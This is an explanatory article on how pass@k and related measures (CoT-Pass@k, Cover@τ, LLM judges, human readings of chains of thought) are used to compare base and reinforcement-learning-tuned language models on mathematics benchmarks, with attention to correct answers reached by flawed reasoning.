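# Counting only validly reasoned solutions when comparing base and reinforcement-learning-tuned language models by pass@k

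## Pass@k and the dispute over what reinforcement learning adds

Developers first train a large language model on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). This pretrained model can continue a document, answer many questions and do a fair amount of mathematics. Further rounds of training usually follow. The model that goes into a round of reinforcement learning is the base model for that round. It is often the purely pretrained model, but sometimes it has had other training first. An instruction-tuned model has learned from examples of requests and good replies, and a distilled model has learned from solutions that a stronger model wrote.

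Such a model usually writes out its working on a mathematics problem before giving an answer. This working is called its chain of thought, or chain for short.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, commonly eight or sixteen. The program compares each final answer with the known one and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. An algorithm then adjusts the network to raise the probability of solutions that score above the group's average and lower the probability of those that score below it. In GRPO, the algorithm behind most of the models discussed here, the weight on a solution is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every solution in a group fails, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from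 that problem. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through muddled reasoning gets the same reward as one that is soundly reasoned.

RLVR makes models much better at solving problems on the first attempt. The dispute is over whether the training gives them new ways of solving problems or only makes them do reliably what they could already do occasionally.

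### One attempt and many

The usual score, pass@1, is the chance that a single sampled solution is correct, averaged over problems. It measures typical success. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and this climbs quickly. A problem that the model gets right once in a hundred attempts adds almost nothing to pass@1, yet 256 attempts will contain at least one success 92% of the time.

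Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k at large k to measure whether a model can solve a problem at all, since average accuracy is lower when a model solves hard problems only unreliably. If RLVR adds new ways of reasoning, the RL-tuned model should solve more problems than its base model even when both get hundreds of tries. The share of problems that a model solves at least once within its budget of k tries is its coverage. Yue and colleagues limited k to 1,024 and point out that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution.

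Pass@1 and coverage can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves one problem with probability 0.10 on each sample and another with probability 0.01, and training changes these probabilities to 0.90 and 0. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%. But the trained model's pass@k can never exceed 50%, while the base model's exceeds 50% at k = 18 and reaches 96% at k = 256. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes the published results to this pattern, in which training brings some problems closer to certain success and makes others less likely to be solved.

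### The crossover in mathematics

Yue and colleagues compared four pretrained models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, with RL-tuned versions released by the SimpleRL-Zoo project. The project had trained these versions with GRPO on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), rewarding only correct answers. Yue and colleagues tested the models on GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench and two American school competitions, AMC23 and AIME24. Minerva differs from the others in having many physics questions and free-form answers.

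Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could use up to 16,384 tokens per solution. The researchers sampled from both at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which favour likely tokens and cut off the least likely ones. They drew 128 solutions per problem for MATH500, Minerva and GSM8K, and 1,024 for AIME24 and AMC23.

In every comparison, the RL-tuned model was ahead at k = 1, and the base model overtook it at some k in the tens or hundreds, called the crossover. On Minerva, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two RL-tuned models known for strong AIME24 results, were nearly 30% ahead of their base models on that test at k = 1 but behind them at the largest k.

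Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes correct solutions turn up more often without creating new ones, and that the base model limits what the tuned model can do. Besides the pass@k curves, they found that the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME24 problems at least once, while its tuned version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Raising the tuned model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's did not close the gap. Distillation, by contrast, lifted the whole pass@k curve above the base model's. They also found that the base model assigns high probability to the tuned model's solutions, though this check covered only two problems with sixteen solutions each.

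Their own training runs give a less uniform picture than the headline does. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
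| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The crossover depends a good deal on how long one trains. After 150 steps, the tuned model trails the base model by 0.8 points on Omni-MATH, about seven problems, and is still ahead on MATH500 at k = 256. Most of the decline comes in the next 300 steps, which add only about 3 points to pass@1. Three of the six algorithms tested ended level with the base model or slightly above it on the Omni-MATH test at k = 256.

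Whether a crossover is found also depends on how one tests for it. All the points on a pass@k curve come from the same pool of samples, so an error bar at each k cannot establish that two curves cross. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) introduces a test that requires the tuned model to lead reliably at some small k and trail reliably at some larger k. Yang applied it to nine public RL-tuned models, including the four from SimpleRL-Zoo. One narrowly passed, and none passed after a correction for the number of comparisons. This does not refute the reported crossovers, since Yang used a different pool of 1,000 problems and a crossover can exist but be too small for the test to confirm.

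The token limit strongly affected whether a tuned model fell below its base as k grew. For DeepScaleR, a 1.5B model tested on the same 1,000 problems at each limit, there was no such crossing at 8,000 tokens. One appeared at 16,000 but was not statistically supported, and the one at 32,000 was. Unfinished solutions count as wrong, and at 8,000 tokens the distilled base model ran out of room on 30.6% of its solutions, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR. With 32,000 tokens and 1,060 fresh competition problems, two tuned 1.5B models crossed below their distilled base between k = 11 and k = 63, while two 7B models showed no supported loss. In Yang's own training runs from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, all four GRPO variants fell behind the base near k = 200 and stayed behind up to k = 4,096.

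I would not call the crossover universal, then, and some results go the other way altogether.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tracked the small model OLMo-2-1B across 13 training checkpoints on GSM8K and found that coverage within 256 samples rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports mixed results with 1,024 samples. After RLVR on mathematics, the number of problems a Qwen model solved fell from 27 to 25 out of 30 on AIME 2024 but rose from 23 to 25 on AIME 2025. A Gemma model fell from 20 to 18 on AIME 2025.

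### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Of the two AIME 2024 problems that the Qwen model lost, the base model had answered one correctly three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. Pass@k counts both problems as solved because it checks only final answers. Determining whether the base model reached a correct answer by valid reasoning on each problem requires reading the chains of thought in those four samples.

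Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, based their case on the fact that a sample can reach the right answer by wrong reasoning (a false positive solution). Each additional sample is another chance for this to happen. AIME is especially vulnerable because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random would "solve" 0.1% of the problems at k = 1, 12% at k = 128 and 64% at k = 1,024. Real models don't guess uniformly, so these figures only show how fast lucky answers can accumulate. Yue and colleagues had also recognized this problem, so they read some of the reasoning chains by hand.

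One of Wen and colleagues' examples comes from AIME 2024. Four points A, B, C and D lie on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and form a rhombus whose diagonals cross at the origin. The task is to find the largest number that is less than BD² for every such rhombus.

One sound solution starts from the fact that the diagonals of a rhombus are perpendicular, so if BD has slope m, then AC has slope −1/m. Substituting y = mx into the equation of the hyperbola gives BD² = 480(1 + m²)/(6 − 5m²). Both lines meet the curve only if m² lies strictly between 5/6 and 6/5. BD² increases with m² in that range, so it can get arbitrarily close to 480, its value at m² = 5/6, but can't reach it.

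The base model Qwen2.5-32B also answered 480. Its chain of thought concludes that ABCD is a square because the diagonals are perpendicular, but a square's diagonals must also be equal in length. It then uses a for the length of the diagonal, defines P as the point where the diagonals meet, and places P at (a/2, a/2), although the problem puts that point at the origin. It obtains a² = 480 by requiring P to lie on the hyperbola.

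The first mistake alone would have given the wrong answer, because the square that fits on this hyperbola, the case m² = 1, has BD² = 960. The second mistake, a misplaced point, halves this to the correct answer, 480. The model that Wen and colleagues used as a judge flagged both steps, but a checker that compares only final answers marks the solution correct.

None of this shows which model benefits more from luck, because the RL-tuned model can also reach right answers by chance. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026, a different Yang) compared 20 RL-tuned models with the models they started from, all of which already wrote long chains, and checked 144 physics problems that only the tuned model had solved in eight tries. Only 3.5% of these held up when Yang resampled or read them. Guessing is also a weaker explanation for the 9-point gap on Minerva, where many answers are free-form, than for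 a gap on AIME. The objection overturns the crossover only if the base model's rare successes are false positives more often than the tuned model's.

### Valid chains and faithful chains

Wen and colleagues propose to count a sample only if its answer is correct and its chain of thought is valid, a measure they call CoT-Pass@k. A chain is valid if its steps are correct and sufficient to establish the answer. A reader can judge this from the text of the chain, without knowing anything about the model that produced it.

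A chain is faithful if it shows how the model actually arrived at its answer. A chain can be valid without being faithful, and the reverse is also possible. A model might recall the answer to a well-known problem and write a flawless derivation for it, in which case the chain would be valid but unfaithful. The hyperbola chain is invalid, but it may still be a faithful record of how the model got to 480, since the text alone doesn't let us rule that out.

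The stricter count tests only whether a solution is valid. Wen and colleagues instruct their model judge to check for accurate computation, consistent logic and missing steps, then decide whether the solution is sound. They do not instruct it to consider where the answer came from, so a base model that has memorised a correct solution passes, as it would under the ordinary count.

### The answer-only dispute in 2026

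Much of the work in 2026 has still scored only final answers and asked why coverage falls and whether better training can prevent it. Yuan, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, blame updates spent on problems the model can already solve. A problem solved once in eight tries already has a pass@256 of practically 1, so more training on it cannot extend coverage but still narrows the range of solutions. By concentrating training on problems without a success so far, they raised the pass@256 of a 7B model on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%. That is a gain of three problems out of 30, and on three other benchmarks the gain over the base model was between 0 and 0.4 points. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report an average pass@256 gain of 9.8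 points over five starting models, most of them instruction-tuned or distilled, compared with a change of −0.5 points under plain RLVR. However, their method includes 20 to 43 teacher-written solutions per round, so the gain cannot be credited to RLVR alone. Some of the starting scores also look implausibly low, such as the 0% on AIME 2024 at the first attempt for the distilled model that Wen and colleagues trust as a judge of mathematics. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the loss to problems that the base model solves only rarely. A group of eight samples seldom contains the correct solution, and updates from other problems can pull the model away from it before it earns any reward. Keeping the model close to its base on such problems gave a pass@256 of 73.0%, against 69.1% for the base model. But Zhou's figures for the base model and for one plain GRPO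 run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, so they cannot serve as an independent replication of the crossover. Yang's study of crossovers also attributes the loss to a small minority of problems, the 2–3% of base-solved problems on which the tuned model settles on one repeated wrong answer. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) goes further and argues, from an idealised model of training, that every gain in pass@1 lowers pass@k at large k.

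## How the validity of reasoning enters the calculation

CoT-Pass@k is the ordinary pass@k calculation with one number changed.

### Estimating pass@k from a pool of samples

Nobody knows a model's true success probability on a problem, so researchers estimate pass@k from samples. The obvious way is to draw k solutions to each problem and record whether any of them is correct. This is right on average, but each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1, so the result can change a good deal from one run to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, set out the estimator that later work on RLVR adopted. They draw a larger pool of n samples per problem, count the c correct ones, compute

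pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and average over problems. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the pool, without putting any back, are all wrong. The formula therefore averages over every group of k that the pool contains, instead of relying on one group. Chen and colleagues used n = 200 for values of k up to 100.

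Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate c/n into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate of pass@k. The estimate is too low on average because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so sampling errors in p raise that term more than they lower it. With 4 correct samples out of 64, this shortcut gives 0.40 at k = 8, and the unbiased formula gives 0.42.

An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. When k = n, only one group of k samples can be drawn, so each problem contributes either 0 or 1. A curve that runs to k = 1,024 on 1,024 samples therefore has no averaging within each problem at its right-hand end, where the claimed crossovers matter most.

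The estimate also holds only for the temperature at which the researchers sampled. For one 679-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since higher temperatures give more varied samples, which help when only one has to be right. A curve based on a single temperature can therefore understate a model's ability at small or large k.

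### Counting approved solutions instead of correct answers

Wen and colleagues keep this formula and replace c with d, the number of samples that have both a correct final answer and a valid chain:

CoT-Pass@k = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

A sound chain of thought that ends in a wrong answer is not counted, so d cannot exceed c, and CoT-Pass@k cannot exceed pass@k on the same samples.

In practice, d is the number of samples with a correct answer whose reasoning chain a judge approves. The formula then gives an unbiased estimate of the probability that k samples include at least one such sample. This equals the probability that they include a validly reasoned solution only if the judge is right.

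Suppose a model attempts one problem 64 times, gets the right answer 4 times, and the judge approves 1 of those 4 chains. A random group of 8 attempts contains no correct answer if all 4 are among the 56 left out. This has probability (56 × 55 × 54 × 53) / (64 × 63 × 62 × 61), or 0.58, so pass@8 is about 0.42. The probability of missing the one approved chain is 56/64, so CoT-Pass@8 is 0.125. The table extends this example to k = 64 and adds the case in which the judge rejects all four chains.

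| k | pass@k (c = 4) | CoT-Pass@k, one chain approved (d = 1) | CoT-Pass@k, none approved (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With one approved chain, the two measures are far apart at k = 32 but equal at k = 64, because a group of 64 is the whole pool and must include that chain, so the three false positive solutions make no difference. With no approved chain, the measures differ by 1 at k = 64. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) points out that the difference at k = n, averaged over a benchmark, is therefore the share of problems that have a correct answer but no approved chain. On AIME, which has 30 problems, each such problem adds 3.3 points to the difference.

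CoT-Pass@k is fairly lenient at large k, because a single correct answer whose reasoning is judged valid earns full credit for the problem. If a model gets 100 correct answers in 1,024 attempts and reasons badly in 99 of them, it still gets full credit at k = 1,024. The same happens if the reasoning is bad in all 100 and the judge mistakenly approves one.

Wen and colleagues therefore also track P(CC|CA), the probability that the chain is correct given that the answer is correct. For a single problem, this is d/c, or 0.25 in the example above, and drawing more samples does not push it towards 1. Multiplying it by the success rate c/n gives d/n, which is CoT-Pass@1.

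P(CC|CA) does not measure how many problems a model can solve, and it is undefined for a problem with no correct answers. If training lets a model get its first few correct answers on hard problems, but with poor reasoning, its average P(CC|CA) can fall even though it reasons as well as before on every other problem. The average also gives every problem equal weight. A model with 60 valid chains out of 60 correct answers on one problem and 0 out of 2 on another has an average of 50%, although 97% of its correct answers have valid chains.

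### What the judge has to decide

Each model in these comparisons produces tens of thousands of chains, too many for people to read. Wen and colleagues gave the job to DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled from its much larger reasoning model R1. The judge sees the problem and the solution but no reference answer. Its instructions tell it to list any faults it finds, even if the final answer is correct, under five headings:

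- calculation errors, in arithmetic or algebra
- logical errors, such as an invalid inference
- conceptual errors, where the solution misunderstands or misuses a definition or idea
- omissions, which include missing steps and incomplete justification
- anything else

In the hyperbola solution, for instance, the judge classed the claim that the rhombus is a square as a conceptual error and the misplaced point as a logical error. Only the judge's final yes or no enters the calculation. The error categories carry no weights, so a missing justification can disqualify a solution just as a false theorem can.

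Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a closely related measure, Verified Pass@N, in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. It also counts a sample only if the answer is correct and a judge accepts the reasoning, but the judge is Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro. They draw 2N samples for each problem, so even at the largest N the score averages over different sets of N samples. At that N, a problem with one accepted solution among the 2N samples scores one half, whereas with only N samples it would score 0 or 1.

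The instructions differ too. Mang and colleagues give Gemini the reference answer and require it to explain how a flawed method still reached that answer. They tell it to ignore slips that the solution later corrects, which Wen and colleagues' prompt does not mention. But they also tell it to report anything imprecise, including division by a variable without first ruling out zero, even if zero turns out not to matter.

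One of their examples shows how such choices can change the way a solution is classified. A process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find its starting point. The solution correctly shows that one round takes (x, y) to (−x, −y + 2), so two rounds return any point to its original position and the starting point must also be (−7, −1). It then checks the answer by running the process forwards, but gives (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) in the third round. Mang and colleagues call the derivation rigorous but still classify the solution as a false positive, under errors that do not affect the outcome. A more lenient judge would say that the derivation alone establishes the answer and that the faulty check is superfluous. Two studies could therefore classify such a solution differently even if both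 judges read it correctly.

Missing steps raise a similar difficulty and could favour one side of the comparison. Mang and colleagues had people grade several commercial models, and OpenAI's o4-mini wrote such terse solutions that the graders sometimes struggled to assess them, which may have raised its count of false positives. A base model that writes only a few lines could similarly lose credit when compared with a tuned model that writes out every step. But longer solutions also have more places to go wrong. In Mang and colleagues' own experiments, longer responses were somewhat less likely to pass verification (a correlation of −0.24), though harder problems probably also lead to longer responses.

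### Three judgments and three voting rules

A model judge samples its output like any other language model, so it can approve a chain on one reading and reject it on the next. Wen and colleagues had the judge assess each chain three times and calculated CoT-Pass@k under three rules:

- any-correct accepts the chain if at least one judgment approves it
- majority-correct accepts it if at least two do
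- all-correct accepts it only if all three do

Their graphs show the results as a band.

Wen and colleagues use the all-correct rule to limit wrong approvals and the any-correct rule to limit wrong rejections. Suppose the judge approves an invalid chain 20% of the time and its three verdicts are independent. The chain then passes under all-correct with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, compared with 10% under majority-correct and 49% under any-correct. The order reverses for wrong rejections of valid chains, which are least likely under any-correct and most likely under all-correct.

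The three verdicts are not fully independent, because the same model checks the same text each time with the same instructions. If it can't detect a certain kind of mistake, it will probably miss it all three times, and the three rules will then agree on the wrong verdict. A narrow band therefore shows only that the judge is consistent, and it may still be inaccurate.

Wen and colleagues also read some of the chains themselves, focusing on problems where the model had a small positive pass@k and a CoT-Pass@k of zero. This check can find valid chains that the judge rejected, but not invalid chains that the judge approved, because the selection excludes problems with an approved chain.

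Some judgments end without a verdict, for example because the judge runs out of tokens. Taşaltı and colleagues, who reran the procedure with the original prompt and several judges, count these as rejections under any-correct and all-correct. Under majority-correct, they exclude them and compare approvals with rejections. A chain with one approval and two unfinished judgments therefore passes under majority-correct but fails under all-correct, even though the judge never rejected it.

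Judging the reasoning takes a lot of compute. In Taşaltı and colleagues' main comparison, ten models wrote 78,080 solutions, of which 20,059 had the right answer. Two of the judges, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, assessed each of those 20,059 solutions three times. They wrote 0.82 and 0.92 tokens, respectively, for each token the ten models wrote, so using either judge nearly doubled the output needed for pass@k alone.

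Judging one correct solution took between 10,000 and 24,000 tokens, depending on the judge. The 8B judge from the original study was at the top of that range, averaging 7,900 tokens per judgment. Only correct answers go to the judge, so the total rises with accuracy. For a tuned model that gets half of its 30 × 1,024 AIME samples right, the 8B judge would write about 360 million tokens at that rate. A base model with few correct answers would require far fewer.

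### How far guessing can go

If lucky guesses are the main worry, there may be easier ways to deal with them than reading every chain of thought. The number of lucky guesses to remove depends on how many answers are possible and how a model guesses.

A uniform guesser has a 64% chance (1 − 0.999^1024) of hitting an AIME answer within 1,024 tries. On a 30-problem exam, it would answer about 19 problems correctly on average by guessing alone.

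This baseline assumes every sample is a guess and the guesses are spread evenly. The result is very sensitive to both assumptions. If only one sample in ten ends in a guess, the probability drops from 64% to 10%. If those guesses come from a shortlist of 100 plausible numbers that includes the right one, the probability returns to 64%.

There is some evidence that models can produce a shortlist of likely answers without written reasoning. Mang and colleagues had a model answer problems from four benchmarks this way and collected its 64 most likely answers to each. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. Sixty-four different numbers picked at random from AIME's range would include it 6.4% of the time. For an AIME problem whose answer is 540, the candidates included 600, 768, 900 and 480, so the model could at least roughly estimate the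 answer's size. Mang and colleagues suspect that it had memorised some answers during pretraining, though they acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. Recalling an answer isn't quite the same as guessing it, but pass@k still counts a correctly recalled answer as a success.

The simplest remedy is to leave out the tasks on which guessing works best. *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on a training method in which a model helps to improve itself, excludes pure multiple-choice tests from its pass@k comparison because a random guesser with four options per question finds the right one within 16 tries 99% of the time. On the four remaining mathematics benchmarks, the trained model stays ahead of its base model up to k = 128. On BBEH, a test of general reasoning with a wide range of possible answers, the base model catches up at k = 4, and random guessing is unlikely to explain a crossover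 that early.

### Requiring a minimum success rate

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) propose a more general correction, Cover@τ. It is the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of a model's samples are correct. Cover@0.2, for instance, counts a problem only if at least one in five samples is correct, so one lucky answer in a thousand tries is not enough.

Suppose model A solves every problem half the time, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. As k grows, A's pass@k climbs towards 100% and B's stays at 50%, so A scores higher at every k above 1. Cover@τ is the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ. A covers all the problems for any τ up to 0.5 and none above that, while B covers half of them at every τ above zero, so B scores higher once τ exceeds 0.5.

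Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ

At k = 1, every threshold has equal weight. As k grows, the weight shifts towards thresholds near zero. At k = 1,024, thresholds below 0.45% carry 99% of the weight, so pass@1,024 almost entirely measures whether a model ever succeeds.

They demonstrate the problem on a set of probability questions from the OMEGA benchmark, whose test answers take only 30 different values. Their base model, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 tries. Guessing uniformly at random among the 30 values would reach 99% with 128 tries.

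On a version of the task that differs from the training problems, the base model was well ahead of the RL-tuned models at large k. It also did well on Cover@τ for thresholds below 0.01 but fell sharply by τ = 0.025, which suggests that its lead came from very rare successes. It is less clear that these successes were guesses. If the answers in this version are also limited to about 30 values, a uniform guesser would be right 3.3% of the time and would clear the 0.025 threshold on every problem. The base model did worse than that on many problems.

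Rankings among the tuned models also change. Dragoi and colleagues trained the same base model on two algebra tasks from the Reasoning Gym collection and tested it on integration. PPO is an older reinforcement-learning algorithm than GRPO, and KL-Cov adds a penalty that keeps the model's output from becoming too uniform.

| Reasoning Gym, integration (%) | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
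| Base model (instruction-tuned) | 49.7 | 55.7 | 39.7 |
| GRPO | 59.7 | 66.0 | 48.7 |
| PPO | 57.9 | 60.0 | 55.7 |
| KL-Cov | 58.6 | 62.0 | 56.3 |

GRPO scores highest on pass@1 and Cover@0.2 but well below the other two on Cover@0.8, so it solves more problems some of the time but fewer reliably. All three score higher than the base model in every column.

That last result doesn't settle much, because RLVR is known to make models more reliable and Cover@τ at these thresholds favors reliable models. The dispute is about solutions that a base model finds once in hundreds of attempts, and a threshold of 0.2 excludes all of them, including those with valid reasoning. A lower threshold helps only partly. On AIME, τ = 0.01 would require 11 correct answers in 1,024 attempts, which a uniform guesser would almost never achieve. But it would also exclude, without any check of the reasoning, the two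 AIME 2024 problems that a Qwen model answered correctly before RLVR but not after, because the base model had only one and three correct answers in 1,024 attempts.

### What each measure would miss

Four invented problems, each with 64 samples, show where the measures part ways. The table assumes that the judge makes no mistakes.

| Problem | Correct answers | Valid chains among them | pass@64 | CoT-Pass@64 | P(CC\|CA) | Counts towards Cover@0.2 |
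|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but sound | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Rare and lucky | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Regularly right for bad reasons | 40 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Mostly bad reasons, sound once | 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.025 | yes |

Pass@64 treats all four alike. Cover@0.2 correctly rejects the lucky problem, but it also rejects the rare sound solution and accepts the model that is regularly right for bad reasons. This third case is realistic, because a model that checks a pattern for n = 1, 2 and 3 and declares it true for every n may do so in most of its samples, and on many competition problems the pattern does hold. Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores reasoning quality and suggest combining it with a check of the reasoning chain, which would mean applying the threshold to d/n instead of c/n.

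CoT-Pass@64 scores the first three problems as intended but doesn't distinguish the fourth from the first. P(CC|CA) does distinguish them, but it is zero whether a problem has four lucky answers or forty badly reasoned ones.

All four measures consider only solutions with correct final answers, so none of them counts a sound approach that goes wrong in the last line. If a base model often chooses the right method but makes arithmetic mistakes, and RLVR mainly teaches it to avoid those mistakes, all four could count a problem as newly solved even though the base model already had the method.

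## What human readers found

Reading the chains of thought is the most direct way to check whether correct answers come from valid reasoning. People can read only a tiny share of them, so the results depend heavily on which ones they pick.

### The first checks

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) introduced the check that Yue and colleagues later adopted. In *Large Language Monkeys*, they studied how coverage grows with up to 10,000 samples per problem. They wanted to know whether a verifier could recognise good samples by their reasoning, which would be very hard if the model wrote nonsense and then guessed. They read 105 reasoning chains that had led Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, to correct answers on GSM8K, three from each of 35 problems.

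| Share of the model's samples with the correct answer | Chains read | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 15 | 11 | 1 |
| 10–25% | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| 25–75% | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| 75–100% | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The three chains missing from the first row belong to a problem whose official answer is wrong. The model got credit for giving that wrong answer. The much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave it in 10,000 attempts, so the weaker model has a higher pass@k on that problem.

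Of the other 102 chains, 96 were valid. Brown and colleagues call these chains faithful, but they graded the logical validity of the steps. Correct answers reached through invalid reasoning were therefore uncommon, even on problems the model usually got wrong. However, the hardest group contains only four usable problems, and a success rate of a few percent is far above the one-in-a-thousand rate that matters at k = 1,024.

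Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) checked the rarest successes in an older study, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, which presented Minerva, a family of language models trained on mathematical text. They first read the 62-billion-parameter model's most likely solution to each of 100 MATH problems and estimated that 8% of its correct answers were false positives. The rate was below 5% on the easiest problems and 30% on the hardest.

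They then turned to pass@256, which stood at 84.5%. On about 2,000 problems the model found the correct answer at least once, but its most common answer was a different one. On 270 of these it was right exactly once in 256 tries, and the researchers read 25 of those 270 chains:

- 11 were correct
- 4 were correct but skipped steps
- 4 had the right approach with a minor mistake
- 4 used a wrong method
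- 2 were false positives on problems that required reading a diagram

One of the wrong methods came up on a question asking how many integers from 25 to 250 are not perfect cubes. The model took 25³ and 250³ as the first and last cubes in the list, rounded their logarithms to 4 and 7, and concluded that there are 7 − 4 + 1 = 4 cubes. The range does contain four cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216), so the model's final answer was correct.

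Lewkowycz and colleagues estimate a false positive rate of roughly 30% in this group, although the last three labels add up to 40%. Applying 30% to every problem on which the most common answer was wrong, and 8% to the rest, lowers pass@256 from 84.5% to about 68%. Using 40% instead of 30% lowers it to 64%. Both results are probably too low, because most of these problems had more than one sample with the correct answer, and only one needed valid reasoning. The correction is still larger than most gaps between base and RL-tuned models at large k, so it could reverse a crossover if it applied mainly to one of the models.

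### The base model's rare successes

Yue and colleagues made the relevant comparison, between a base model and its RL-tuned version. They selected problems that a model solved in more than 0% but less than 5% of its samples, read every chain of thought that reached the correct answer, and checked whether at least one was valid. At the sample sizes used for their pass@k curves, such a problem has 1 to 6 correct samples on GSM8K and up to 51 on AIME 2024.

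For AIME, the researchers first removed problems that looked easy to guess. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer without any written reasoning, and dropped a problem if the model got it right occasionally but in less than about 5% of attempts. They kept problems it often got right this way, which they thought were probably just easy. On the remaining 18 of the 30 problems, the base model still overtook the tuned one.

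| Problems with at least one valid chain | Base model | RL-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, after filtering | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Visual mathematics | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The base model had seven such AIME problems. The readers left one out because its chain of thought skipped so many steps that they could not decide whether it was valid. In the visual tasks, the base model was the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

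These counts support the view that the base model's coverage reflects valid reasoning. If its rare successes were mostly luck, readers should have found many problems with no valid chain, and more of them for the base model than for the tuned one. For the base model, they found one on GSM8K and one on AIME, or two if the undecided case is counted as invalid. For the tuned model, they found two on each. Not counting these problems as solved would therefore leave the gap between the models roughly unchanged.

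But the samples are too small to settle the comparison. The 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 6 is about 36% to nearly 100%, and for 4 out of 6 it is about 22% to 96%. The base model could be much better or much worse than the tuned one on this measure. If the true rates were 83% and 67%, a study would need about 100 hard problems per model to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

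The choice of problems also doesn't quite match the question, because each model had its own list of hard problems, while the crossover depends on those that the base model solves and the tuned model doesn't. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved four problems that its tuned version didn't, but Yue and colleagues do not report the readings for these separately. They print two of the base model's chains as examples of correct reasoning, but the tuned model also solved both problems.

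Wen and colleagues read chains from the larger Qwen2.5-32B and report that the model frequently reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, but they do not say how many chains they read. Their finding need not contradict the table above, because a model can write mostly flawed chains for a problem and still produce a valid one.

### What happens as samples increase

In a larger study with human readers, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether correct answers reached through flawed reasoning become a bigger problem with more sampling. They compared automatic accuracy, which checks only the final answer, with manual accuracy, which also requires a human reader to accept the reasoning. They used instruction-tuned Llama models and Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on problems from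 MATH, Omni-MATH and three years of AIME.

Most of their curves plot accuracy when a system draws N solutions and submits one. In best-of-N, for example, a second model scores all N solutions and the system submits the one with the highest score. Both kinds of accuracy generally rose with N, but the gap between them persisted. With more sampling, the submitted solution was generally more likely to be soundly reasoned, but false positives remained.

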